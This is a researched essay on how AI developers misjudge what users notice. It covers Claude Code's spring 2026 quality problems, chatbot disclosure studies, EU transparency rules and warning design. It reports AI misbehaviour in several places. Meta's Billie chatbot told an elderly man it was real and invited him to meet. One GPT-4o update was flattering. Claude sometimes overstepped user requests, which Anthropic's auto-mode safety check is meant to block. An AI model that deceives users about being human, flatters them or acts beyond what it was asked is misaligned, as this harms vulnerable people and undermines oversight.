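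Users could notice bugs that the tests missed partly because they make so many requests. Suppose a bug spoils 1% of answers at random. The average score on a test would fall by at most one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for chance. But a programmer who makes 100 requests in a day would have a 63% chance of getting at least one spoiled answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The real bugs were less evenly spread, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people were therefore affected much more than the average user. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

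Anthropic's mistake in this episode was to rely on its tests to detect any loss of quality that users would care about. It may also have doubted the complaints, which would usually be reasonable, since users of any popular chatbot regularly complain that it has got worse. The curse of knowledge can't explain the episode, because Anthropic didn't know about the bugs and its users had better information than it did.

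### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code reads, writes and runs code for programmers, so its users tend to know a lot about software. In March 2026, they began to complain that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* eventually attributed the complaints to three changes the company had made at different times and for different reasons.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model works through a problem before it acts. More reasoning generally gives better results but takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic thought the gain in speed was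 worth the loss in intelligence and explained the change in a message inside the program.

Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. It now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic had measured a small drop in quality on its own tests before the change, but it misjudged how much users would mind. A small drop in the average score could also include a large drop on the hardest tasks, which may be the ones programmers care about most, although Anthropic hasn't published results by difficulty.

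The change of 26 March was supposed to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made the software clear it again at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less of that record, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

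On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote too much. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After more complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

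Anthropic's early replies made matters worse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It later pointed out that it had listed some of the changes in its public changelog. A senior AI executive at AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and some customers cancelled their subscriptions.

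Nolan also reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but denied that it deliberately makes its models worse. Less reasoning uses less computing power, so Anthropic may have had its own reason to prefer the medium setting. A shortage wouldn't explain the bug, which increased the computing power needed to process users' requests.

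### The notices that most users ignored

Before restoring the higher default, Anthropic tried to make the effort setting more visible by adding startup notices and a control for changing the level, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic kept redesigning the notices, presumably because it expected more users to switch, so it seems to have overestimated what users would notice or act on.

Of the four episodes, this is the most plausible example of the curse of knowledge. Anthropic's staff know what "effort" means in Claude Code and that a low setting is a likely cause of a careless answer. A programmer who knows a lot about software may know neither. She may read the notice, take "medium" to be a sensible recommendation, and later blame a bad result on the model or her own prompt.

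Anthropic has reported that most users kept the default, but not why. Some may have understood the notice and preferred medium because it was faster and used less of their allowance. Others may have meant to change the setting but never did. Some users told Anthropic that they wanted high effort as the default and would choose a lower level for simple tasks, so they clearly understood the setting and objected to having to change it. The people who complained may also be different from those who kept the default.

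### Which way the errors went

Written predictions are still missing, so the middle column of this table is partly a reconstruction from what the companies did and later admitted.

| Change | What the company seems to have expected | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | A subtle change that needed no announcement | Underestimated what users would notice |
| Sudden removal of GPT-4o | Users would accept a model that scored better | Underestimated what users would mind |
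| Three Claude bugs | Its tests would reveal any serious decline | Underestimated what users could detect |
| Lower effort in Claude Code | Speed would make up for slightly weaker answers | Underestimated what users would mind |
| Length limit in Claude Code | Shorter text would do no harm | Underestimated the harm to quality |
| Notices about effort | More users would change the setting | Overestimated what users would notice or act on |

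In most of the underestimates, the company had a reassuring average, such as a test score or a rating, while users judged the product by their own conversations. The average is information that users lack, and it can mislead a developer who trusts it, because she assumes that it describes their experience. This differs from the curse of knowledge as psychologists measure it, since she doesn't assume that users have seen the results.

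The table can't show whether companies more often overestimate or underestimate how much users will notice. When a company underestimates it, users complain until the company explains itself, but a company that spends months on an improvement hardly anyone sees usually doesn't publish an apology. Published accounts of failures will therefore contain too many underestimates, even if developers overestimate just as often.

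### Changes to testing, and staff as users

After the flattering update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B test looked good. It also planned to give more weight to its designers' impressions, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle changes. Three months later, it removed GPT-4o without notice. The new checks concerned how a new model behaved, so they might not have shown who would miss the old one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, acknowledge that problems with tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

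Anthropic's history is similar. In September 2025, it promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating complaints. The following spring, its evaluations again failed to reproduce what users were reporting. Its new promises include broad tests of every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and waiting periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less intelligent.

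Both companies also rely on their own staff as users, a practice called "dogfooding" that can reveal faults no prepared test covers. OpenAI's only hint of trouble before the April 2025 update came from this practice. At Anthropic, neither staff use nor code reviews by people and software caught the bug that discarded Claude's reasoning. Many employees were using a version of Claude Code with features still in testing, and an experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce.

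Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact version that the public gets. This should help, but it might not have caught that bug. Anthropic missed the bug even when it tested public versions, because a separate change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

Nor can staff who already know what "effort" means easily tell whether the notice about it makes sense to a newcomer.

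## Whether people know they are talking to a machine

Developers may find it harder to imagine a user who doesn't know that a chatbot is a chatbot than one who misreads a setting. They chose its name and wrote its instructions, so they never encounter it without knowing what it is. Users who don't know also seem to be rare. In the Searchlight survey, only 6% of Americans thought a human in the background writes a chatbot's answers. But the survey question mentioned a chatbot, whereas someone who gets a friendly message on her phone has to work out what sent it.

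### Big sis Billie

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, set off to visit Big sis Billie, a Meta chatbot he had been chatting with on Facebook Messenger and believed was a young woman. He fell on his way to the train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, describes the case using chat transcripts that his family shared.

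Meta put two notices on the screen in the chat with its chatbot Billie. The chat began with the text "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but Billie's first few messages pushed this out of view. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name, in smaller type. Next to the profile picture was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

Wongbandue had doubts anyway. When the chatbot proposed meeting in person, he asked repeatedly whether Billie was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and later gave him a street address and a door code. His daughter thinks that if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real, he probably wouldn't have believed a woman was waiting for him.

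His health makes it hard to draw conclusions about other users. He had a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening. But his wife, a retired nurse, didn't immediately understand the messages either. When their daughter told her that Billie was an AI, she replied, "It's a what?" She may have said this out of shock, but the letters "AI" help only readers who know what they stand for and know that an AI can flirt.

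Meta's internal rules for its chatbots ran to more than 200 pages but did not prohibit them from claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie was still doing both in chats with a Reuters reporter.

The curse of knowledge could explain the missing rule. A Meta employee who read "I'm REAL" would have known that a program wrote it and might have thought it was harmless role play, while a user who had missed the label would have taken it as a sincere answer. But Meta declined to explain the policy, and nobody has published what its staff expected users to believe. The document also permitted false medical advice, so Meta may have tolerated false statements generally. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected the company's wish to increase engagement. If so, Meta could have foreseen some confusion and accepted it.

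### Telling a chatbot from a person

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested whether healthy adults can tell a person from a program. Their 284 participants were psychology students and people from an online recruitment site. In each round, a judge spent up to five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which one was human. Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to pass as human, and told some to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

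| Program | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

Judges had to pick which of two conversation partners was human, so random guessing would have picked each program half the time. They usually recognised GPT-4o, then a common model in ChatGPT, as the machine, even though it was trying to fool them. This gives some support to developers who think users can tell that an ordinary assistant is a machine. But judges picked GPT-4.5 twice as often when it had a persona, and more often than the real person. Companion chatbots usually have a persona, so experience with a standard assistant is a poor guide to what their users will notice.

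Judges who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at recognizing when they were talking to one. This analysis was exploratory and could have missed a modest advantage. Still, it suggests that developers shouldn't put much trust in their feeling that anyone could tell, since they have usually known from the start that it is a machine.

Unlike most people, the judges knew that one of their two partners was a program, and they could compare the two side by side. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or ordered their partner to ignore its instructions, but few tried this. In 61% of games they made small talk, as people in an ordinary chat would.

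People can mistake even a fairly crude chatbot for a person when nobody tells them it is a machine. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI’s Perception as Human*, Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed a trial in which 92 American women exchanged text messages with a chatbot about heart attacks. The trial's researchers had written all the chatbot's messages themselves. It introduced itself as "HeartBot" but never said that it was an AI. Afterwards, 31 of the women (34%) thought they had been texting a human.

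Some women who chatted with HeartBot thought it was human, although a chatbot developer might consider a name ending in "Bot" sufficient disclosure. Recent experience with chatbots made little difference, since 55% of the women who thought HeartBot was human had used a chatbot in the previous month, compared with 59% of the others. The women answered four to six weeks after the conversation and had only two options, so some may have forgotten or guessed. Women who rated the messages as more humanlike were also more likely to think a person had sent them, but they gave both answers in the same survey, so the belief could have raised the rating.

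People also mistake humans for machines. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* compares people who got medical advice from a chatbot, from a human through a computer, or from a human face to face. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had chatted with a machine. The average was 5.92 for the chatbot and 5.12 for the human behind a computer, which suggests many people judged by the setting as well as the conversation. But the face-to-face group averaged 3.10, so some participants may have misread the question.

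In a more recent experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Of those who saw no label, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The conversations took place inside an online survey in July 2026, when chatbots were far more familiar than during the HeartBot trial, and the chatbot wrote long, polished arguments. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between 66% and 98% to any single cause. But the gap shows that a developer could be badly wrong to assume that people who recognise one chatbot will recognise another.

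### Labels that people miss or imagine

A clear label should make it less important for people to recognize a machine unaided, provided they notice the label. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, one group saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Afterwards, 97.8% of this group remembered the label, but 29.5% of the people who had not been shown one also remembered seeing it. They probably knew that they had talked to an AI and assumed that there had been a label on the screen.

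False memories like these would matter more for a label that few people notice. Suppose only 10% of users notice a small label, and the other 90% "remember" one as often as the unlabelled group did (29.5%). If a company surveyed only users who had been given the label, about 37% would say they remembered it (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.295), nearly four times the share who had noticed it. Also surveying people who were shown no label would reveal the problem.

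People can easily miss a less prominent notice. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 774 German adults read a short text about nutrition. For about half of them, a line below the text read, "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." Only 41.5% of these readers later identified AI as the source, although the texts were under 200 words long. The researchers asked only after participants had rated the text and written a message about it to a friend, so some may have read the line and forgotten it.

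Readers who were better educated or knew more about nutrition were more likely to identify the source. If the same holds for chatbots, a developer who tests a label on her colleagues will probably overestimate how many users will notice it. But a page of nutrition advice gives fewer hints that a machine wrote it than a chat window does, so the 41.5% can't be applied directly to chatbots.

People may learn nothing new from a label even when they notice it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far a chatbot changed people's support for a policy on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with one, and the researchers could rule out all but a small effect of the label. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Support in that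 group rose by only 6.3 points.

Participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot, but they were less aware of its goal. A developer who wrote a chatbot's instructions might find both facts equally obvious and disclose the less useful one. The experiment doesn't show which part of the longer notice made the difference, and the notice's effect might fade if people saw such notices every day.

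### Knowing and caring anyway

A notice could correct a person's false belief that Billie is a woman. Someone who worries about hurting a companion's feelings despite knowing that it is software has a different problem, if it is a problem at all. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who turned to chatbots when lonely or upset, and whose conversations mattered to them emotionally even though they knew the chatbots were artificial.

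*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes people who used AI companions. One man told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what had made it worry. Another participant suspected that the platform was partly trying to keep the conversation going, but had still started to imagine how time passed for the companion between chats. Participants said they felt obliged to look after their companions.

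Some people's beliefs about an AI companion change over time. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) quotes a user who recalled that their attachment had grown "to a borderline delusional level" and that the characters had seemed more real and sentient than they were meant to. Someone in that state may be sure that the companion runs on a computer but unsure whether it feels anything. A survey with only the question "Was this a human or an AI?" would count this person as fully informed.

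These accounts come from people who chose to talk about their experiences, so they can't show how common such feelings are. They do suggest that developers could misjudge users even if every user knew they were talking to a chatbot. A developer who treats the chatbot as software may expect anyone else who knows it is a machine to do the same, which would be false consensus rather than the curse of knowledge.

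### Whether reminders help

Reminding chatbot users that they are talking to a machine may do little good if they already know it. The American researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that it could also do harm. UW-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

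The paper criticises laws that require regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human. These laws are based on the assumption that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they keep in mind that it can't feel human emotion. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that people in relationships with chatbots generally know this and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or gossip about them. Since confiding in a companion tends to increase closeness, a reminder might even strengthen the attachment. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, also reports a concern that people may then share intimate details without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

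Reminders could also be painful. People who find comfort in a companion are sometimes sad that it isn't human, and a reminder may make an isolated person feel even more alone. The researchers warn that in the most extreme cases, a reminder that the companion is out of reach in this world could encourage suicidal thoughts. They mention a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join a chatbot in its reality.

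The evidence that reminders do little is better than the evidence that they cause harm. Several studies have found that attached users know what they are talking to, and the label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment didn't noticeably change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. However, that experiment involved one short conversation about politics, and participants had no relationship with the chatbot to protect. The warning about harm rests mostly on reasoning about how lonely people might react. A user's wish to join a chatbot is alarming, but it isn't evidence that a reminder caused it. The researchers would keep reminders, but want studies of when to send them, when to pause them and, as Michigan State University (2026) reports, how to word them.

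Others had already argued for frequent reminders. *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025) collected responses to the Wongbandue case. In it, Livia Garofalo, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, argued that a disclaimer at the start isn't enough when the chat looks just like a chat with a friend. She wanted firm, frequent reminders, especially for children and for people with cognitive impairments or severe mental illness. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) also called for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders could do the most damage in those conversations.

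The two sides seem to have different users in mind. Garofalo was thinking of people who may lose track of what is real, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo focus on those who knowingly seek out a chatbot. A company can't easily tell these users apart, and the same person may move from one group to the other. Robert Mahari of Stanford University, another of Hendrix's experts, thought that most users know their companions aren't human but that some will misunderstand. He doubted that a one-line disclaimer would help either group much, partly because the companion might contradict it.

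The chatbot Billie gave a false answer when asked whether it was real. Interrupting a lonely person every few hours to say they are talking to a machine may carry risks, but those risks don't justify lying to someone who asks.

### The European rule and its exception

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI. A large company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rule doesn't apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, or when the use of AI is obvious, given the circumstances, to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

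A company that wants to use the second exception has to imagine this person. Its staff may well imagine somebody like themselves, and because they already know what the system is, almost any clue looks sufficient to them. Their judgment could be far off. In the HeartBot trial, a third of the women took the chatbot for a human, even though it had "Bot" in its name.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) narrow the exception by making companies assess each system's particular audience. The company must first identify who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target market who could foreseeably come across it. It must then consider how well-informed, observant and careful an average member of that audience is, given their age, disabilities and knowledge of technology. The exception applies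 only if such a person would have "almost no doubt left" that they were dealing with an AI.

The guidelines give examples on each side:

| Obvious, so no notice needed | Not obvious, so notice needed |
|---|---|
| A coding assistant available only to professional developers | A helpdesk chatbot whose replies people may take for a human's |
| An office assistant for trained staff who know that they are using AI | A robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal |
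| A diagnostic tool only for trained health professionals | Virtual reality with lifelike avatars or voices that some users may take for people |
| A character in a single-player game in which clearly no other person can take part | |

The developers of a coding assistant can fairly safely assume that its users understand it as they do, because those users are developers too. But the same model behind a shop's "Chat with us" button reaches people who may have talked to human staff through that button last year. The developers' own knowledge is a much worse guide to whether these people realize they are talking to a machine.

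The guidelines also point out that people can know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one in a conversation. A company therefore can't rely on surveys like Searchlight's to show that its chatbot is obvious. The exception doesn't apply if the general public can use a system and that public includes vulnerable people to whom it is less obvious that they are talking to a machine. Most public chatbots will therefore need a notice, even if nearly all their users would have recognised them without one.

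Some people encounter an AI they didn't choose to use. For example, an AI agent might email a restaurant to book a table, and the owner who reads the email may never have used an agent. Under the guidelines, an agent should disclose that it is an AI and who it is acting for. If the developer can't predict whether an agent will contact people, they should build it to identify itself wherever contact is reasonably likely.

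Developers' knowledge can still affect how they word a notice. The guidelines give "this system uses LLMs" as an example of a notice that isn't enough on its own. The developers who write it probably know that LLM stands for "large language model", but users might not. A vague reference to an "assistant" isn't enough either, nor is a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions.

The guidelines still leave room for guesswork. A company that relies on the exception must be able to show that its system is obviously a machine, but the factors it has to consider don't include a test with actual users. A team could complete the whole assessment by describing users, such as an elderly customer, without asking any of them.

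Under these guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, so Billie's opening notice might have been sufficient for an ordinary chatbot. But periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for companions and in other situations where people may become attached or be misled. The guidelines don't set an interval, and they warn that people stop noticing messages they see too often. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature, as Wongbandue did several times, or seems likely to be confused about it. *Show your work* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, says that a machine asked whether it is a machine "must answer honestly".

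The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after translation and formal adoption. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations. Article 50(1) didn't depend on the guidelines and took effect in August.

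### Reminders by the clock

New York law requires chatbots to tell people that they aren't human at the beginning of a conversation and at least once every three hours, as Horwitz reported in 2025. California has also passed a law requiring regular reminders, according to UW-Milwaukee. With a fixed interval, companies don't have to guess what users know, but the reminders take no account of what a user has just said. Wongbandue's entire exchange with Billie came to about a thousand words, so a three-hour timer might never have gone off, and he had already received a notice at the start. Timed reminders will appear most often to people who talk to a chatbot for hours at a stretch, including some of the isolated users whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

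## How assumptions about users decide which safeguards are built

A label that identifies a chatbot as an AI protects only the people who read and understand it. A company's choice of safeguard depends partly on what it thinks users will work out for themselves. A team that expects people to spot a problem will probably add a notice or do nothing. If it expects many to miss the problem, it has a reason to change the default, add a step or remove the feature, as OpenAI did when it removed the checkbox that let search engines list ChatGPT conversations.

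### What a wrong estimate does to the decision

Suppose one million people see a risky option in an app. The developers think 95% of them understand it, which would leave 50,000 at risk. A redesign would cost $1 million, or $20 for each of those people, so the team decides it would be wasteful and adds a line of small print instead. Then someone tests the option on ordinary users, and only 60% understand it. That puts 400,000 people at risk and lowers the cost of the redesign to $2.50 for each of them, so the team may now consider it necessary.

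Some people at risk will never choose the option, and others will choose it and escape harm by chance. But the estimate still determines how much good the redesign seems to do.

The formula for the curse of knowledge takes a simple form if it counts the people who don't understand:

estimated number at risk = (1 − w) × true number at risk

With w at 0.5, about the highest value from the laboratory studies, the team would expect 200,000 people to be at risk instead of 400,000. The redesign would look half as valuable as it is, which could easily change a close decision. For the team to expect only 50,000, w would have to be 0.875. A team that expects so few has probably made some other mistake as well, or never made a real estimate.

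### Remove the hazard, guard against it, or warn

Safety engineers have a standard order of preference for dealing with a dangerous product. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) explains that a manufacturer should first try to design the hazard out, for example by replacing the flammable propellant in a can of hair spray. If that isn't feasible, the manufacturer should guard against the hazard. A factory press that works only when the operator holds down two switches, one with each hand, keeps fingers out of the way whether or not the operator is paying attention. Warnings come third, and they can accompany a safer design but shouldn't replace one.

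NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the US government's version for workplaces, has five levels and also puts removing the hazard first. WorkSafe Saskatchewan's *Hierarchy of controls* (2026) groups warnings with training and procedures. It describes all three as more likely to fail because they depend on people's decisions and on conditions such as time pressure and fatigue.

Laughery and Wogalter use reclining car seats to show why companies don't always follow the order. If a passenger reclines far back while the car is moving, the shoulder belt no longer touches their chest and can't protect them properly. Nearly all manufacturers address this with a warning in the owner's manual. Studies found that most people don't know about the danger, but understand it once someone points it out.

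Manufacturers had other reasons to keep the reclining seat, since they believed customers wanted it and a tired driver could stop and rest in it. They may also have known that few people read the manual. So the curse of knowledge may not explain their decision, even though an engineer who knows about the belt might find the danger obvious.

### How well warnings work

A warning can fail because people don't notice it, don't understand it, or understand it and carry on anyway. Even modest losses add up. If 80% of users notice a warning, 80% of those understand it and 80% of those act on it, only about 51% do what it recommends (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The curse of knowledge could make a developer overestimate how many people notice and understand a warning, but it has less to do with whether they comply.

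Warnings can still be useful. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) combines 243 results from 66 articles and finds that the effect depends on the label's purpose. For labels meant to make people cut down or stop, the average correlation was 0.32 with attention but only 0.18 with behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For labels about using a product safely, the correlation with behaviour was 0.39. People may find it easier to follow an instruction than to give up something they enjoy. A reminder to check a chatbot's answers is an instruction about safe use, but following it takes away some of the convenience that attracted people to the chatbot.

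Another meta-analysis, described in UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions*, found no sign that e-cigarette warnings encouraged people to smoke instead. Its main results concern interest and intentions, though, which don't always lead to changes in behaviour.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a reminder to verify AI advice, much like the notices on real chatbots. In the study, 400 Americans answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in each of two jars. They first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers deliberately included bad advice. For one group, every piece of advice ended with the reminder.

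The researchers wanted people to follow good advice and reject bad advice, so they calculated a ratio:

appropriate reliance = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow advice equally often whether it is right or wrong. The reminder significantly raised the ratio for the logic questions but not for the jars. Two other methods were more elaborate. One highlighted words the model was unsure of, and the other hinted at the answer without stating it. Neither significantly raised the ratio for either task.

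None of the three methods significantly improved people's final answers. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% to 46% after people saw the chatbot's advice. It would have reached 62% if they had always known whether to trust themselves or the chatbot. Each participant answered only four questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see all the time.

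A disclaimer might even make some people more trusting. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes a participant who gained confidence in an AI because its disclaimer made it seem aware of its limitations. The study was an exploratory survey of 52 people and found no significant effect of where the disclaimer appeared. Participants' ratings are a poor measure of what the disclaimers did, because they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 for texts that had none and 3.26 for texts with one in a banner at the top.

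### Permission prompts that people approve

An AI agent can do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions, because it may delete files or send private data to the wrong place. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In practice, such a prompt is closer to a warning than a guard. The agent can't continue without an answer, but the prompt works only if the user reads it, understands the command and is willing to refuse.

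Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. A later report, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because someone who studied every prompt would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe and useful. Anthropic notes that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

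The company's experiment is more informative. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

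The testers almost certainly did not forget what a dangerous command looked like during a single session, so the decline was probably due to inattention. The low starting figure is harder to interpret because the testers worked in an artificial environment, where a destroyed file would have had no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own work.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses an AI model to check the riskier actions. It blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the user's request, and Claude then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for permission. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026, at first only for teams whose administrators approved it. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new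 sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

The new check makes mistakes too, and in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The company also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, because they let its agent do more work.

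Anthropic hasn't published what it expected when it first added the prompts, so the 13.6% figure doesn't show that it misjudged users. But it measured how people behaved and then changed the default, whereas the team with the risky option relied on a guess.

### What practitioners expect of users

Some AI developers don't assume that users share their knowledge. In *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 developers in Europe about privacy. Ten said that AI had become much easier to use, even for people without technical knowledge, and some feared that these users lacked a "basic understanding" of it. Six worried about uninformed or reckless use. One thought the biggest risk was that people were becoming "more and more uncritical" about what happened to their data.

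These developers had heard of many ways to protect privacy, but said that few were widely used apart from familiar ones such as removing identifying details. They criticised some of the more advanced methods as slow, expensive or hard to apply. So developers can expect users to be confused and still not build a safeguard. Only four of the 25 thought that users were ultimately responsible for protecting privacy, while nine named governments and eight named AI providers.

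These developers clearly knew that other people know less than they do, although they may still have underestimated how common the confusion is. They may have been more aware of the problem than most developers, because they had agreed to talk about privacy and received the questions in advance.

Developers may also look for the wrong kind of problem. In *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who worked on AI products and found that the interviewees saw privacy work as action against a predefined set of intrusions. A team could work through such a list without considering a user who publishes her own conversation by mistake, since nobody has intruded on her.

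The information companies publish seems to suit technical readers best. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) argues that much of the work on explaining data practices and risks assumes far more technical knowledge than most users have. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 250 users and 94 people who build AI products. They found that 73% of builders but only 29% of users knew about system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's tests, limits and risks. They also found that 53% of builders and 28% of users thought current transparency practices met their needs very well.

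Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to builders' greater power over what information companies provide and in what form. The curse of knowledge could produce the same gap if builders wrote documents that seemed clear to themselves and assumed that others would find and understand them. The survey can't distinguish between the two explanations because its questions to builders covered their own needs, not what they thought users knew.

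### Other reasons to choose a notice

A notice is usually cheaper and quicker than a redesign and leaves the feature in place, so a company may prefer a notice even if it knows exactly how many users will miss it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI. More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other development. Staff often have too little time for proper evaluations, and managers tend to resist work that would cost money or delay a launch.

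Developers may also know little about their users because they seldom meet them. Deng and colleagues found that more companies had begun to involve users since 2023, but mostly indirectly, through user researchers, and after the main features were finished. By then, a team can easily reword a notice but may have to delay the launch to redesign the feature.

Legal advice can favour a notice too, since a company can point to it in court whether or not anyone read it. But a notice isn't always legally safe. According to In Compliance's *Navigating the "Safety Hierarchy"*, experts for injured customers often cite the safety hierarchy to argue that a manufacturer should have made a safer design instead of relying on a warning.

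To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know what the team predicted and why it made its choice:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Curse of knowledge | Developers overestimated what users knew by more than similar people who didn't know the product |
| Revenue or engagement | The team predicted the confusion correctly but rejected a stronger safeguard because it would reduce sales or use |
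| Launch deadline | The team planned a redesign and dropped it to save time, without changing its estimate of what users knew |
| Legal advice | Lawyers asked for the notice regardless of how many users would read or understand it |
| No access to users | People who knew neither the product nor its users made predictions as bad as the developers' |

Internal forecasts, design proposals and emails could supply much of this evidence, but companies rarely publish them. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed are a limited substitute. Interviews were the most common method, and only two of the papers reported controlled experiments. A manager can tell an interviewer that a deadline ruled out a redesign, but she is much less likely to report the curse of knowledge, because people don't notice when it affects them.

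Developers may also judge the importance of a problem differently from users. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jakesch and others in which the American public gave transparency, accountability and privacy a higher priority than AI practitioners did. If developers assume that users share their priorities, they are making a false-consensus error, which better information about what users know wouldn't correct.

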